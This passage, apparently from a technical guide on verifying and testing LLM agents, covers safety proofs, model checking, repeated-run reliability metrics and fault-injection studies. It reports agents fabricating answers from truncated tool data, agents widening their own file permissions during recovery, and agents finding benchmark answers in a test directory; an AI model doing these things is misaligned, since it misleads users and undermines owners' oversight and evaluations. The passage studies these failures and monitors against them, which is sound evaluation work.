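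One safety proof covers a sequence node with two children. The first child protects the robot, for example by driving to a charger when the battery runs low, and the second carries out any other task. The combination is safe if two conditions hold. The second child must not be able to change the state by more than some distance d in one step. The first child must be able to return the robot to a state where that child counts as successful, without entering the unsafe region, from any reachable state within distance d of such states. In the battery example, no single step of the task may use more power than the robot can spare and still reach the charger. As long as both conditions hold, the developer can replace the second child without proving safety again.

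A fallback node can make an agent more robust. Suppose each of the node's two children succeeds within a limited time from a certain set of starting states. If the second child always ends in a state from which the first can succeed, the node succeeds from every starting state that either child can handle, and its time limit is at most the sum of theirs. For example, the first child might drive a robot through a doorway, which works if the door is open, and the second might open the door. The robot can then start with the door open or closed.

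The second result describes a fallback that repairs the situation and hands control back, like the recovery measures in Nav2, rather than an independent route to the same goal. If opening the door leaves the robot's arm stretched across the doorway, the second child ends in a state that the first child cannot handle, and the guarantee no longer holds. A fallback that sometimes fails at random does not meet the conditions either, because it is not certain to succeed within any time limit.

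### Proving one subgoal at a time

The contracts introduced earlier allow the same division of work for any goal-plan tree. The developer first proves that each plan for a subgoal satisfies the subgoal's contract. In the proof for the parent plan, the developer then treats the subgoal as a single step that may do anything its contract permits, including fail. This proof does not depend on how many plans the subgoal has or what happens inside them, so a developer who adds a payment route only has to prove that the new route satisfies the contract.

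The reduction is greatest when several parts run at the same time. Two agents with 1,000 states each can have up to a million combined states, but checking them separately involves only 2,000. Dennis and colleagues checked their rescue robots separately. They proved that the searching robot sends a message when it believes it has found someone, and that the lifting robot frees the person after receiving such a message. Assuming that messages always arrive, they then derived that the two robots together succeed.

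Such a proof can fail to carry over to the whole in several ways:

- The parts share something that no contract mentions. The dust and photography tasks ran into this: a contract for either task that said nothing about storage would have hidden the conflict.
- Each part waits for the other. Suppose one agent promises to pay once the other has confirmed, and the other promises to confirm once the first has paid. Both keep their contracts by doing nothing.
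- A failed plan leaves the world in a state that its fallback's contract excludes, as when the card refund times out before the bank transfer.
- The parts make assumptions about the environment that cannot all be true at once. Every proof is then valid, and none of them applies.

A proof completed before deployment may no longer hold if the agent later changes its plans. Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning*, outline an agent that detects when one of its actions has stopped working, for instance because of a worn rover wheel, and looks for a replacement. They assume that a changed plan needs a new proof, but suggest that a full one may be unnecessary if the new action achieves all or part of what the old one did. They leave open exactly when this is the case. If learning from failure could be dangerous, as with a drone in flight, they consider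 a controlled stop safer than an attempt to recover.

### What a proof covers

A proof covers the agent's program, or a model of it, together with a model of everything the program interacts with. The refund agent shows how much depends on what that last model includes. In the nine-state model, a payment that has timed out has either moved the money or never will. A real payment can also still be in progress and arrive an hour later. If the model included this outcome, a status check that looks only for completed payments would find none, the agent would make the transfer, and the customer would be paid twice. The original proof was correct, but it applied only to a model without slow payments.

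Every result in this section depends on similar assumptions. BehaVerify's models assume that the environment does not change during a tick and that each node returns immediately. AJPF tries every combination of sensor readings but does not check whether the readings are true. None of the tools examines the code of a payment service or the motor of a robot arm. Developers have to test those parts separately, and an owner should ask for the list of assumptions along with the proof.

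The proofs for BDI agents and behaviour trees also depend on a fixed set of plans. If an agent writes a new plan while it runs, a proof about the old plans does not cover it.

### Model checking and LLM agents

An agent built on a large language model (LLM) can do that. Its next action also depends on a long transcript, and the same transcript can produce different actions, so a model checker cannot practically search the LLM itself.

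With a small neural network, an exact search is still possible. Serbinowska and colleagues trained two networks to steer a drone around 22 obstacles on a ten-by-ten grid. The only inputs were the positions of the drone and its target, which have 10,000 combinations, so BehaVerify ran each network on all of them and recorded the outputs in a table. Both networks provably avoided every obstacle. The network that was right on all of its training examples also always reached the target, but the one that was right on 99.95% of them could stop moving and never get there. Such a table is impossible for an LLM, whose possible inputs include every text that fits in its context. A verifier must replace the LLM with something simpler, and what a proof means depends on the replacement.

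The most cautious replacement is a component that can choose any available action at every step. *Agentproof* (2026) in effect does this for agents whose developers have laid out the steps as a graph. It extracts the graph from four common frameworks, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google's Agent Development Kit, so nobody has to write a model by hand. It then looks for structural faults, such as dead ends and unreachable exits, and checks safety rules about the order of steps, such as requiring human review before the agent can reach a destructive tool. When it finds a fault, it returns a path that demonstrates the problem. Checking a graph of up to 5,000 nodes took less than a second, and faults were common in the 18 workflows examined.

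Some researchers doubt that such faults matter much. *Lean4Agent* (2026) argues that advanced LLMs seldom make structural mistakes, and that a well-formed workflow offers little assurance that its steps do what they should. Eighteen selected workflows cannot show how common structural faults are in practice. But the point about well-formed workflows is correct either way, and *Agentproof* does not check whether an LLM's output is true. A graph may include a human review before every deletion, and the LLM may still give the reviewer a misleading summary.

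Treating the LLM as free to choose anything works well for safety rules that the harness enforces. Suppose the refund agent's harness blocks every payment call until the policy service has approved the refund and a status check is clear, and stops the run after 4 payment calls or 30 actions. Its decisions depend on two yes-or-no facts and two counters, which have at most 2 × 2 × 5 × 31 = 620 combinations. A model checker can search them all and prove that no payment call gets through without approval, whatever the LLM writes. The proof would still hold if the LLM were replaced.

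A proof holds for the agent only if the model includes every way the agent can act. If the agent can also run arbitrary commands on a computer where the payment service's password is stored, it can pay without using the payment tool, and the proof doesn't cover that route.

The same assumption is of little use for showing that the agent achieves anything. A component that may choose any action may also choose to check the status 30 times and never pay. The model checker will return this run as a counterexample to "an approved customer gets the money", and excluding it requires an assumption about the LLM. A developer can assign probabilities to the LLM's choices, as PRISM allows. But these have to be estimated from past runs and may change with the wording of a request or a new version of the model, so the result is a forecast rather than a guarantee.

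A harness can also check a plan after the LLM has written it and before the agent carries it out. ReAcTree's language model, for instance, joins its subgoals with sequence and fallback nodes, so its plans already have the form of a behaviour tree. The checking times reported for BehaVerify are short enough that a harness could verify a tree of a few dozen nodes without a noticeable delay. The leaves are difficult to verify because someone must have described in advance what each action can change and how it can fail. A subgoal that the LLM has written in ordinary language, such as "sort out the customer's complaint", has no such description.

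Dantas and colleagues found no system that gives formally grounded safety guarantees for whole-task plans. They also warn that verification may rest on inaccurate formal models. So the proofs available in 2026 concern the fixed parts of an LLM agent, which are its workflow, permissions and limits. How often the LLM makes good choices within those limits has to be measured.

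## Measuring reliability over repeated runs

An LLM agent may succeed at a task in one run and fail in the next, so a tester has to run each task several times. The average success rate is a poor summary of the results.

### At least one success, or success every time

Testers use two measures for repeated runs, pass@k and pass^k. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of customer-service tasks, introduced pass^k, the chance that all k runs succeed. If each run succeeds independently with probability p, pass@k is `1 − (1 − p)^k` and pass^k is `p^k`. When p is 90%, at least one of eight runs is almost certain to succeed, but the chance that all eight succeed is only 43%.

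The first measure suits work in which someone can pick out a good result and discard the rest, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests. The second suits an agent whose every run has consequences, such as one that pays refunds.

The spread of success rates across tasks matters as much as the average. Suppose an agent always succeeds at half of its tasks and succeeds 80% of the time at the other half. Its average success rate is 90%, and the chance that all eight runs of a task succeed averages 58%, compared with 43% for an agent that succeeds 90% of the time at every task. The first agent is also easier to manage. If its owner can recognise the harder tasks in advance, a person can take those over and the agent can do the rest alone.

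Real agents' success rates vary widely from task to task. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites an early τ-bench result in which GPT-4o, now an old model, succeeded at 61% of retail tasks on one try and at 25% on all eight tries. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, the second figure would have been 2%.

*τ-bench* estimates pass^k from n runs of a task with c successes by dividing the number of ways to choose k successful runs by the number of ways to choose any k runs, `C(c,k) / C(n,k)`. With nine successes in ten runs and k = 8, this gives 9/45, or 20%. Raising the observed 90% success rate to the eighth power gives 43%, but this method overestimates pass^k on average.

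*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) uses such a shortcut for 507 business tasks with 20 runs each. It estimates GPT-5.2's chance of succeeding in all 20 runs at 11.8%, although the model did so on only 44 tasks (8.7%). The estimates are still useful for comparing models. Kimi-K3 solved 93.9% of the tasks at least once, more than any other model, but its estimate for all 20 runs is 17.6%, compared with 47.5% for Claude Opus 5. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on a single run and second on all 20. An owner who chose an agent by its single-run score could easily pick a less dependable one.

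Averages can also hide the effect of an update. If an update makes an agent reliable on ten tasks and unreliable on ten others, the average may not change, but customers who need the second ten will notice. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those that an agent always, sometimes or never solves, and compares two settings on the same tasks.

### Easy questions, asked sixteen times

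Models can be inconsistent even on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions are grouped into 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on one try, but averaged 86% when they had to answer all four versions correctly four times each.

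Small differences in accuracy on a single try became large when a model had to be right on all sixteen tries. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try (91.2% against 97.8%) and 29.4 points behind on all sixteen (63.0% against 92.4%). GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were concentrated in a few questions that it nearly always got wrong. If they had been spread evenly over all questions and runs, it would have answered only about 70% of questions correctly on all sixteen tries.

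Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model never got right in six runs, and the rest came from questions that it sometimes got right. Retries can help only with questions that a model sometimes gets right, and switching models may not help with the others. In one family of questions about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant.

These percentages do not predict everyday failure rates, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong during development. The models also had no tools and gave a single answer. An agent chains many such answers, so one error in reading a picture or a form can make a long run fail.

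### Twelve measures of reliability

A success rate also doesn't measure how an agent behaves when conditions change or how much harm its failures do. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose twelve metrics in four groups, based on practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They tested 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026, running each model five times on every task from two benchmarks, GAIA and the airline part of τ-bench. The 165 GAIA questions require web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. They used only 26 of the 50 τ-bench airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

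The table gives the lowest and highest scores from Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which the same team publishes. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Group | Metric | What it measures | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether runs of one task all succeed or all fail | 0.55–0.87 |
| Consistency | Action mix | Whether runs use the same kinds of action equally often | 0.77–0.90 |
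| Consistency | Action order | Whether runs take their actions in the same order | 0.58–0.78 |
| Consistency | Resources | Whether runs cost about the same in money, time and calls | 0.68–0.81 |
| Robustness | Faults | Success when tools fail, relative to normal | 0.81–1.00 |
| Robustness | Environment | Success when data formats and tool interfaces change, relative to normal | 0.82–1.00 |
| Robustness | Prompt | Success when the request is reworded, relative to normal | 0.76–0.96 |
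| Predictability | Calibration | Whether tasks given 80% confidence succeed 80% of the time | 0.36–0.93 |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Whether successes get higher confidence than failures | 0.54–0.75 |
| Predictability | Brier score | How close stated confidence is to the actual outcomes | 0.43–0.84 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule | 0.67–0.99 |
| Safety | Harm severity | How mild the violations are when they occur | 0.39–0.88 |

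Success rates ranged from 17% to 80%, but the overall reliability score, which averages the first three groups, ranged only from 0.69 to 0.87. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average could hide a rare disaster. They conclude that two years of rapid progress in capability brought only small gains in reliability.

Part of this contrast comes from the definition of consistency. If a task succeeds in a share p of its runs, its outcome consistency is `(2p − 1)²`. Five successes or five failures in five runs score 1, while four successes score 0.36. An agent that used to fail a task every time and now succeeds four times out of five has become more useful but less consistent. The least accurate model scored 0.80 for outcome consistency and the most accurate 0.85. Consistency scores can therefore stay flat while the number of failures falls.

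The discrimination scores are more worrying for an agent with fallbacks. A score of 0.5 means that stated confidence separates successes from failures no better than chance, and the most accurate model scored 0.54. Such an agent should not use its stated confidence to decide when to fall back. The scores for action order also matter, because the order of actions determines the state in which a failed plan leaves things for the next one.

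The results have changed since the preprint of February 2026, which covered 14 models. The original consistency formula mistakenly scored a task 0 whenever its five runs disagreed at all, so the preprint's scores of 30% to 75% were, in effect, the share of tasks on which all five runs had the same outcome. The team also found that agents could find GAIA's answers in a file in the test directory and on public websites, and blocked access to both. The overall trend stayed the same after these corrections and the addition of newer models. The newest models tested are GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all of which have successors, so the tracker does not show how reliable the best agents are at the end of 2026.

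In *New Paper*, a post about the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan discuss how they could be wrong. If reliability kept rising in a straight line, agents would reach 100% in three years. The researchers doubt this will happen because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. They also think an agent acting alone in high-stakes work would need to succeed 99.9% to 99.999% of the time before its unpredictability stopped mattering.

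### How many runs a claim needs

Demonstrating such a rate takes far more runs than most benchmarks contain. If an agent fails with probability p, then n independent runs all succeed with probability `(1 − p)^n`. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n. After n runs without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n, because an agent with a higher rate would succeed in all n runs less than 5% of the time.

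A claim that the agent fails less than 0.1% of the time thus needs about 3,000 clean runs. If failures occur during the test, the claim needs more runs:

| Claimed failure rate | Runs needed with no failure | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| Below 0.1% | About 3,000 | About 4,700 | About 6,300 |
| Below 0.01% | About 30,000 | About 47,000 | About 63,000 |

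The tester has to choose the number of runs before starting. Someone who extends the test after each failure until the results look good will make false claims more than 5% of the time.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculated in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a program that has run for t hours without a failure has only a 50% chance of running for another t hours without one. They assumed a constant failure rate and an observer with no other knowledge of the program. By the same reasoning, a refund agent that has completed 3,000 runs without a failure has about an even chance of failing within the next 3,000, which would take three days at 1,000 requests a day.

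They were mainly concerned with software that must fail less than once in a billion hours, a common requirement for aircraft. For an even chance that the software will run another billion hours without failing, it must first run without failure for a billion hours of testing, or about 114,000 years. Other evidence, such as a good record with similar products, helps only modestly. To conclude from a thousand-hour test that software will run for a million hours, an observer must in effect have believed it before the test began.

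Littlewood and Strigini therefore discuss designing the surrounding system so that nobody has to rely on such software alone. They cite British guidelines for nuclear power, under which engineers may never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. A system that must be safer than that needs separate protection, which for an LLM agent could be a payment limit in the harness.

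### What weakens the evidence

The calculation applies only to the version of the agent that the tester ran. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault worse than the old one, and that only another long period without failures can restore confidence. Replacing an agent's LLM is a much larger change than repairing one fault. Strictly, the count starts again whenever the model, the prompt, a tool or the harness changes, so the log should record the version of each. The owner should also use a fixed version of the model if the provider allows it.

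The test tasks must also resemble the real ones in kind and proportion. This is difficult because, as Rabanser and colleagues note, agents may meet websites, tools and requests that their designers never listed. A refund agent tested on ordinary requests may do worse when an airline strike brings in thousands of unusual ones. The owner can draw test tasks from recent real requests and repeat the test when the mix of requests changes.

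Runs of the same task are rarely independent. Suppose an agent made no mistakes in five runs of each of the 26 τ-bench tasks. If all 130 runs were independent, we could say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 2.3%. But if each task either always succeeds or always fails, the four repeats add no information, and the 26 tasks only show that the rate is below about 11%. Runs on the same afternoon can also be affected by the same outage or faulty database. To support a claim about rare failures, a tester should use most runs for new tasks and repeat tasks to learn how consistent the agent is.

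Finally, a run can pass the check and still have failed. If the check misses half of all failures, 3,000 passing runs show that the failure rate is below 0.2%, rather than below 0.1%.

### Recording rescued runs

Two agents with the same success rate can depend on their fallbacks to very different degrees. Suppose each completes 970 of 1,000 refunds. The first completes 960 by card refund and 10 by falling back on a bank transfer. The second completes 700 by card refund and 270 by bank transfer. If the transfer service goes down for a day, the first agent's success rate falls to 96% and the second's to 70%. The second agent also starts many more fallbacks after a failed plan has changed the situation.

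The rescue rate can also give early warning. If the bank transfer works nine times out of ten and the card service's failure rate rises from 5% to 30%, the agent's success rate falls only from 99.5% to 97%, but the share of runs that need a rescue attempt rises sixfold.

Many recoveries never appear in the agent's transcript because a tool library or the harness repeats the call before the model sees an error. In the published pseudocode for Rabanser and colleagues' fault test, 20% of calls have a fault, but the code around the tool then makes up to three attempts to recover, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. Only about a tenth of the faults (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), or about 2% of all calls, reach the agent. The high scores for fault robustness are therefore weak evidence that the models themselves can recover.

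The log should record every attempt, including those made inside libraries. Each entry needs the subgoal, plan, attempt number, error, cost, check result, and the layer that triggered any retry. The owner can then build a table like the one below, which uses invented figures for 1,000 approved refunds.

| Subgoal | Attempt that passed the check | Runs | Final outcome: success | Honest failure | Silent failure |
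|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the order | First search | 940 | 915 | 19 | 6 |
| Find the order | Second search | 50 | 44 | 2 | 4 |
| Find the order | None | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Return the money | First card refund | 850 | 848 | 0 | 2 |
| Return the money | Second card refund | 60 | 58 | 0 | 2 |
| Return the money | Bank transfer | 59 | 53 | 0 | 6 |
| Return the money | None | 21 | 0 | 21 | 0 |

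The agent succeeded in 959 of 1,000 runs, including 111 in which the first card refund had failed. Silent failures were rare when the first card refund passed the check (2 of 850) but more common after a bank transfer (6 of 59), so the transfer needs a stricter check. The second search for an order rescued up to 44 runs, but 4 of the 50 runs that relied on it ended in silent failure, perhaps because the agent had found the wrong customer's order.

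To fill in the last column, the owner has to compare a random sample of runs with independent evidence, such as bank records, rather than rely on the agent's own reports. The owner should sample rescued runs more heavily. The table counts each subgoal separately, so the owner should also keep the complete traces to see which runs needed more than one rescue.

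## Testing recovery by injecting faults

An agent's log shows only how it recovered from failures that occurred, and many failures are rare. If the card service is down for one refund in a thousand, a tester who runs 100 refunds has less than a 10% chance of seeing how the agent responds. Fault injection lets the tester cause failures instead of waiting for them. A layer of software between the agent and its tools makes a chosen tool fail at a chosen moment.

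### Why ordinary tests miss the fallbacks

Tests of conventional software also concentrate on what happens when things go well. *Exceptional Behaviors* (Hora and Fraser, 2026) monitored the test suites of 25 Python systems. Only 21.4% of the functions that the tests ran ever raised an exception, the usual signal of an error, and half of those did so in at most one call in ten. The tests called one function almost 1.3 million times, and it raised an exception once. These figures show how rarely a typical test enters an error path, but they don't measure how many error paths the tests missed, because some functions have no errors to signal.

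Neglected error-handling code can do great damage. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) studied 198 user-reported failures in five widely used distributed systems, such as databases spread over many machines. Forty-eight of the failures were catastrophic, meaning that they affected most or all users. In 92% of these, the software signalled a non-fatal error and then handled it wrongly. Simple tests of the error-handling code would have exposed the fault in 58% of the catastrophic failures. Some handlers were empty or contained only a comment such as "TODO".

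LLM agents encounter some errors by chance during testing. In *Harness-Bench* (2026), 403 of 1,400 runs with full marks contained at least one error. But these errors include the agent's own mistakes, such as calling an unavailable tool, and testers can't rely on an outage or an outdated record turning up by chance. In *When Tools Fail* (2026), Zhu, Ma and colleagues criticise existing benchmarks for following a "happy path" on which every tool works and returns correct information.

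### Planning the faults

The tester first chooses the types of fault. A loud fault produces an error message, while a quiet one returns a result in the right format with the wrong content. A campaign needs both because agents respond to them differently. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, injected faults into 24 multi-step tasks. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with a loud fault and 58.8% of runs with a quiet one. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of runs with no injected fault, so they would have reported some problems in the other runs even without the faults. The six models were versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3, none of them a leading model in late 2026.

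The tester next decides whether each fault is temporary or lasting. *Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) explains why this should not be left to chance. If the injector draws a new outcome at every call, an agent that blindly repeats the call looks robust whenever the fault clears, while an agent that makes a sensible choice looks bad whenever the fault persists. The paper therefore assigns each run in advance to one of three situations: the original tool can still work, only an equivalent tool will work, or no route remains.

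Scores differ greatly between types of fault. In Zhu and colleagues' benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of tasks when all tools worked, 49% when one tool gave a temporary error, and 27% when it gave a lasting one. The model completed about 6% when a tool returned wrong content without an error message.

The tester then chooses which call the fault will affect. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) specifies a tool and, if necessary, part of its input, and injects the fault into the first matching call. An agent can avoid such a fault by taking a route that involves no matching call. Zhu and colleagues prevent this by attaching the fault to whichever of several equivalent tools the agent calls first. With either method, the log should record whether the fault was triggered. Kraishan's "missing tool" fault was triggered in only 71% of runs, because in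 the others the agent never called the tool.

If the injector sits beneath the harness's automatic retries, many faults never reach the model, as in the fault test by Rabanser and colleagues. To test the model's own recovery, a tester has to inject faults above those retries.

Each fault also needs a known way to recover. Otherwise a run may fail only because the task had become impossible. Zhu and colleagues list every valid route through a task before writing the request given to the agent. They also include tasks with no alternative route, where the right response to a lasting fault is to stop.

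Finally, the tester checks the real final state, such as the bank's record of payments, and compares it with runs that had no fault. Without this comparison, the tester could mistake ordinary variation between runs for an effect of the fault. In Kraishan's experiment, two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Only the missing tool clearly reduced recovery below that baseline, to 39.9%.

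A small campaign for the refund agent could begin with these four faults:

| Injected fault | Duration | Where it strikes | Way out | Required final state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The card service answers "unavailable" | One call | First card refund | Status check, then the same refund again | One payment; the agent reports "paid" |
| The bank declines the card | Whole run | Every card refund | Status check, then bank transfer | One payment; the agent reports "paid" |
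| All payment tools refuse | Whole run | Every payment call | Handover to a person | No payment; the agent reports "not paid" |
| The search returns another customer's order | One call | First search | Notice the wrong name and search again | One payment, to the right customer |

Once the agent handles single faults, the tester should combine them. Yuan and colleagues found that 77% of the failures they studied needed more than one triggering event, but 90% needed no more than three. The order of events usually mattered. For the refund agent, a useful pair is a declined card followed by a failed status check. Faults that occur after an action has taken effect, such as a lost confirmation of a payment, need their own tests and safeguards.

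### Nine faults and four agents

Kaynar and colleagues built a test environment called RetryRealistic to test how agents recover from faults. Its agents have eight tools, which work on real files, small databases, a local web server and a restricted command line, so a "permission denied" error comes from the operating system. Each of the 30 tasks has a known answer and a designed alternative route, and the minimum number of tool calls ranges from two to seven, depending on the task. Four agents each attempted every task three times for each type of fault that applied to it, making 2,100 runs with a planned fault.

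Kaynar and colleagues sorted the final answers into three groups. A correct answer gives the right result by any valid route. A fabricated answer states a wrong or unsupported value as fact, which makes the run a silent failure. An honest failure either reports that the data is unavailable or gives no result.

| Agent's model | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 5.5% | 26.9% |
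| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0% | 18.7% | 48.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 19.0% | 18.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9% | 25.9% | 55.2% |

Haiku recovered almost as often as DeepSeek but fabricated more than three times as often. Just over half of its failures were silent, compared with about a sixth of DeepSeek's. An owner who looked only at the first column would miss this. The two Llama models date from 2024, and neither of the other two is among the strongest models of late 2026. The percentages also reflect how well each model handles the tasks in general, not only how well it recovers.

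Fault type explained more of the variation in fabrication than the choice of model did, but most of the variation came from other factors. The next table combines results from all four agents.

| Fault | If the agent repeats the call | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated data | Truncated again | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed output | Same corruption | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
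| Permission denied | Fails again | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Timeout | Works half the time | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Network error | Works half the time | 58.3% | 13.9% | 27.8% |
| Login required | Fails again | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Script ends with an error | Fails again | 55.6% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
| Not found | Fails again | 58.6% | 11.1% | 30.3% |
| Database locked | Works half the time | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

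The 38.3% figure for truncated data is probably too low, because Kaynar and colleagues included runs in the average even when the fault changed nothing. This happened in 84 of the 307 runs with this fault, for instance because the result had only one row.

Denied access led mostly to honest failure, partly because the environment stopped agents from changing a file's permissions. When Kaynar and colleagues lifted this restriction, DeepSeek's rate of correct answers on denied files rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. An owner may not want agents to recover this way. If the specification forbids an agent to widen its own permissions during recovery, a run that does so violates the specification even if its answer is correct.

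### Silent ingestion

Kaynar and colleagues found that agents that retried more fabricated less often. When a lasting fault produced a visible failure, agents that repeated the call at least three times fabricated in 7.0% of runs and failed honestly in 82.2%. Those that repeated it at most once fabricated in 20.7%.

When a call returned truncated or malformed data, agents seldom repeated it. In 554 of the 609 runs with such a fault, they repeated the call at most once, and 27.8% of these runs ended in fabrication. Kaynar and colleagues call this silent ingestion, meaning that the agent accepts faulty data without retrying or mentioning a problem and bases its answer on that data.

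The retry counts alone don't prove this explanation, since agents chose when to retry. A second experiment gives stronger evidence. Kaynar and colleagues kept the tool and the timing of the fault the same and varied only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs after misleading partial data, in about 20% after an empty result, and in 16.0% after a refusal. The difference was large for DeepSeek (25% after partial data, none after a refusal) but small for the weakest Llama model (37% and 33%).

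When Kaynar and colleagues made the agents act without first reasoning in text, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, while the share of correct answers barely changed. More reasoning does not always help, though. Kraishan compared three models that have a special reasoning phase with their ordinary versions, and the reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often. They changed their plan more often but recovered no more often. The ordinary versions were also told to work step by step, so the study did not compare reasoning with no reasoning.

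Kaynar and colleagues told agents to report unavailable data and never to invent a value. This helped only when the agent already knew that something was wrong. Fabrication fell from 15% to 6% after a denied permission, but stayed at about 40% after truncated data, because the agents hadn't noticed the gap.

### Checking answers against tool outputs

Kaynar and colleagues then added a monitor to look for the problems that agents had missed. It uses Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than the agents', together with ordinary code. After an error has appeared, Sonnet reviews each step and may send the agent a correction, such as to stop repeating a call that cannot succeed. When the agent submits its final answer, the monitor works through up to four checks:

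- If the answer contains no value that code can check, the monitor asks the agent to restate its result.
- For sums, averages and counts, code recalculates the value from the rows that the agent retrieved.
- For other answers, code looks for the main values in the tools' outputs and objects if none of them is there.
- Sonnet judges whether the answer addresses the question that the task asked.

If the monitor objects, the agent may revise its answer once. A mistaken objection therefore need not destroy a correct result.

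With the monitor, correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% of runs and fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. With the code alone, without Sonnet's final check, 54.7% of runs were correct and 13.4% contained fabrication. The monitor helped the weaker agents most, with Llama-3.1-70B rising from 33% to 55% correct. Haiku fabricated less, but its correct answers also fell by 5.7 percentage points, perhaps partly because the recalculation misread some tasks. The step-by-step review added an average of 6.4 model calls to runs in which the agent took about 11 steps.

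The monitor helped least with truncated data, the most harmful fault, where fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. Truncation produces no error, so the monitor never intervened in 224 of 324 such runs. A total calculated from half the rows is also consistent with the rows that the agent received. A check needs independent information to catch the problem, such as the number of rows the table should contain.

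### Scoring a run

Suppose a task asks for the total revenue in a sales table. The tester knows that the answer is $48,750. The injected fault returns only half of the rows, which add up to $32,000. The run could end in several ways:

- The agent notices the gap, finds the remaining rows in another file and answers $48,750. The answer is correct.
- The agent answers that the table is incomplete and that it can't give the total. This is an honest failure.
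- The agent answers "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00", as one did in Kaynar and colleagues' experiment. This is a silent failure, because the person who receives the figure has no reason to doubt it.

The scorer first compares the stated total with $48,750, and needs to read the rest of the answer only if the total is missing or wrong. An answer such as "The rows I received add up to $32,000, but some seem to be missing" is an honest failure, although a program that looks only for a wrong number would classify it as fabricated. Kaynar and colleagues also count a run that ends without any answer as an honest failure. An owner should count those runs separately, because the agent has not told anyone that it failed.

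Kaynar and colleagues had two LLM judges read the whole traces of 216 runs and label the agent's behaviour, for example as "retry loop" or "drifted from the goal". The judges chose the same label for only 67% of the runs. When they compared the final answers with the known results, they agreed on 94%. Corrected for agreement by chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect, the figures are 0.58 and 0.91. Labels are harder to agree on because one trace can fit several of them, while a final answer such as a total of $48,750 can be checked against a single known value.

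Kraishan had similar trouble getting a human and an LLM to agree on whether an agent had acknowledged a fault or explained it away. Their corrected agreement was 0.47, and it rose to 0.69 when they only had to decide whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. Such labels can still help a developer find out why a run failed, but the developer should not use them to decide whether it failed.

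### When advice makes recovery worse

*AgentFaultBench* (Sachin Gupta, 2026) tested whether telling agents how to respond to faults helps them recover. The agents worked in a private installation of GitLab, a platform for software projects. Each task was to read some files, check the existing issues, create one new issue, write a report, verify the result and return a short structured answer. The request supplied the exact text of the issue and the report, so the tasks tested execution and not writing.

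In an experiment with 1,944 planned runs, agents that tried to finish too early received either recovery advice or a neutral reminder that they could take one more turn. The advice lowered GPT-4o mini's success by 8.3 percentage points, from 142 to 124 of 216 runs. It made no clear difference to GPT-4.1 mini or GPT-4.1, and all three models are now old.

In 20 cases, GPT-4o mini succeeded with the neutral reminder but failed with the advice. All 20 involved rate limits, which temporarily refused requests for one or five seconds because there had been too many. After the advice, each agent called none of the six tools still available and reported that it could not finish. The advice ended with an instruction to report the task as incomplete if a required step remained blocked. That instruction may have caused the agents to stop early, but Gupta could not separate its effect from that of the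 rest of the message.

A later policy did help GPT-4o mini by telling it which operations had actually taken place and what to do next. On new versions of the tasks, the agent reached the correct final state in 161 of 192 runs, compared with 142 with neutral feedback. The gain comes from better information as well as advice, and a real harness may not always have that information.

Two much stronger models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, had little to gain from the extra advice because they already completed the recoverable cases in these later experiments without it. In a separate experiment, however, the original advice hurt Sol, which lost 17 of 215 paired comparisons with the neutral reminder and won none. Every loss came during a burst of server errors.

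Other studies found that a suitable hint can greatly improve recovery. In Zhu and colleagues' benchmark, a prompt that warned of possible failures raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate from 49% to 75.5% on temporary errors, and from about 6% to more than 25% on wrong content. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) reports that agents could often recover once they knew which problem they faced. But an instruction in Kraishan's prompt to check every result had no measurable effect. An owner should therefore test a recovery instruction with injected faults, just as they would test a code change.

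### The right result by the wrong procedure

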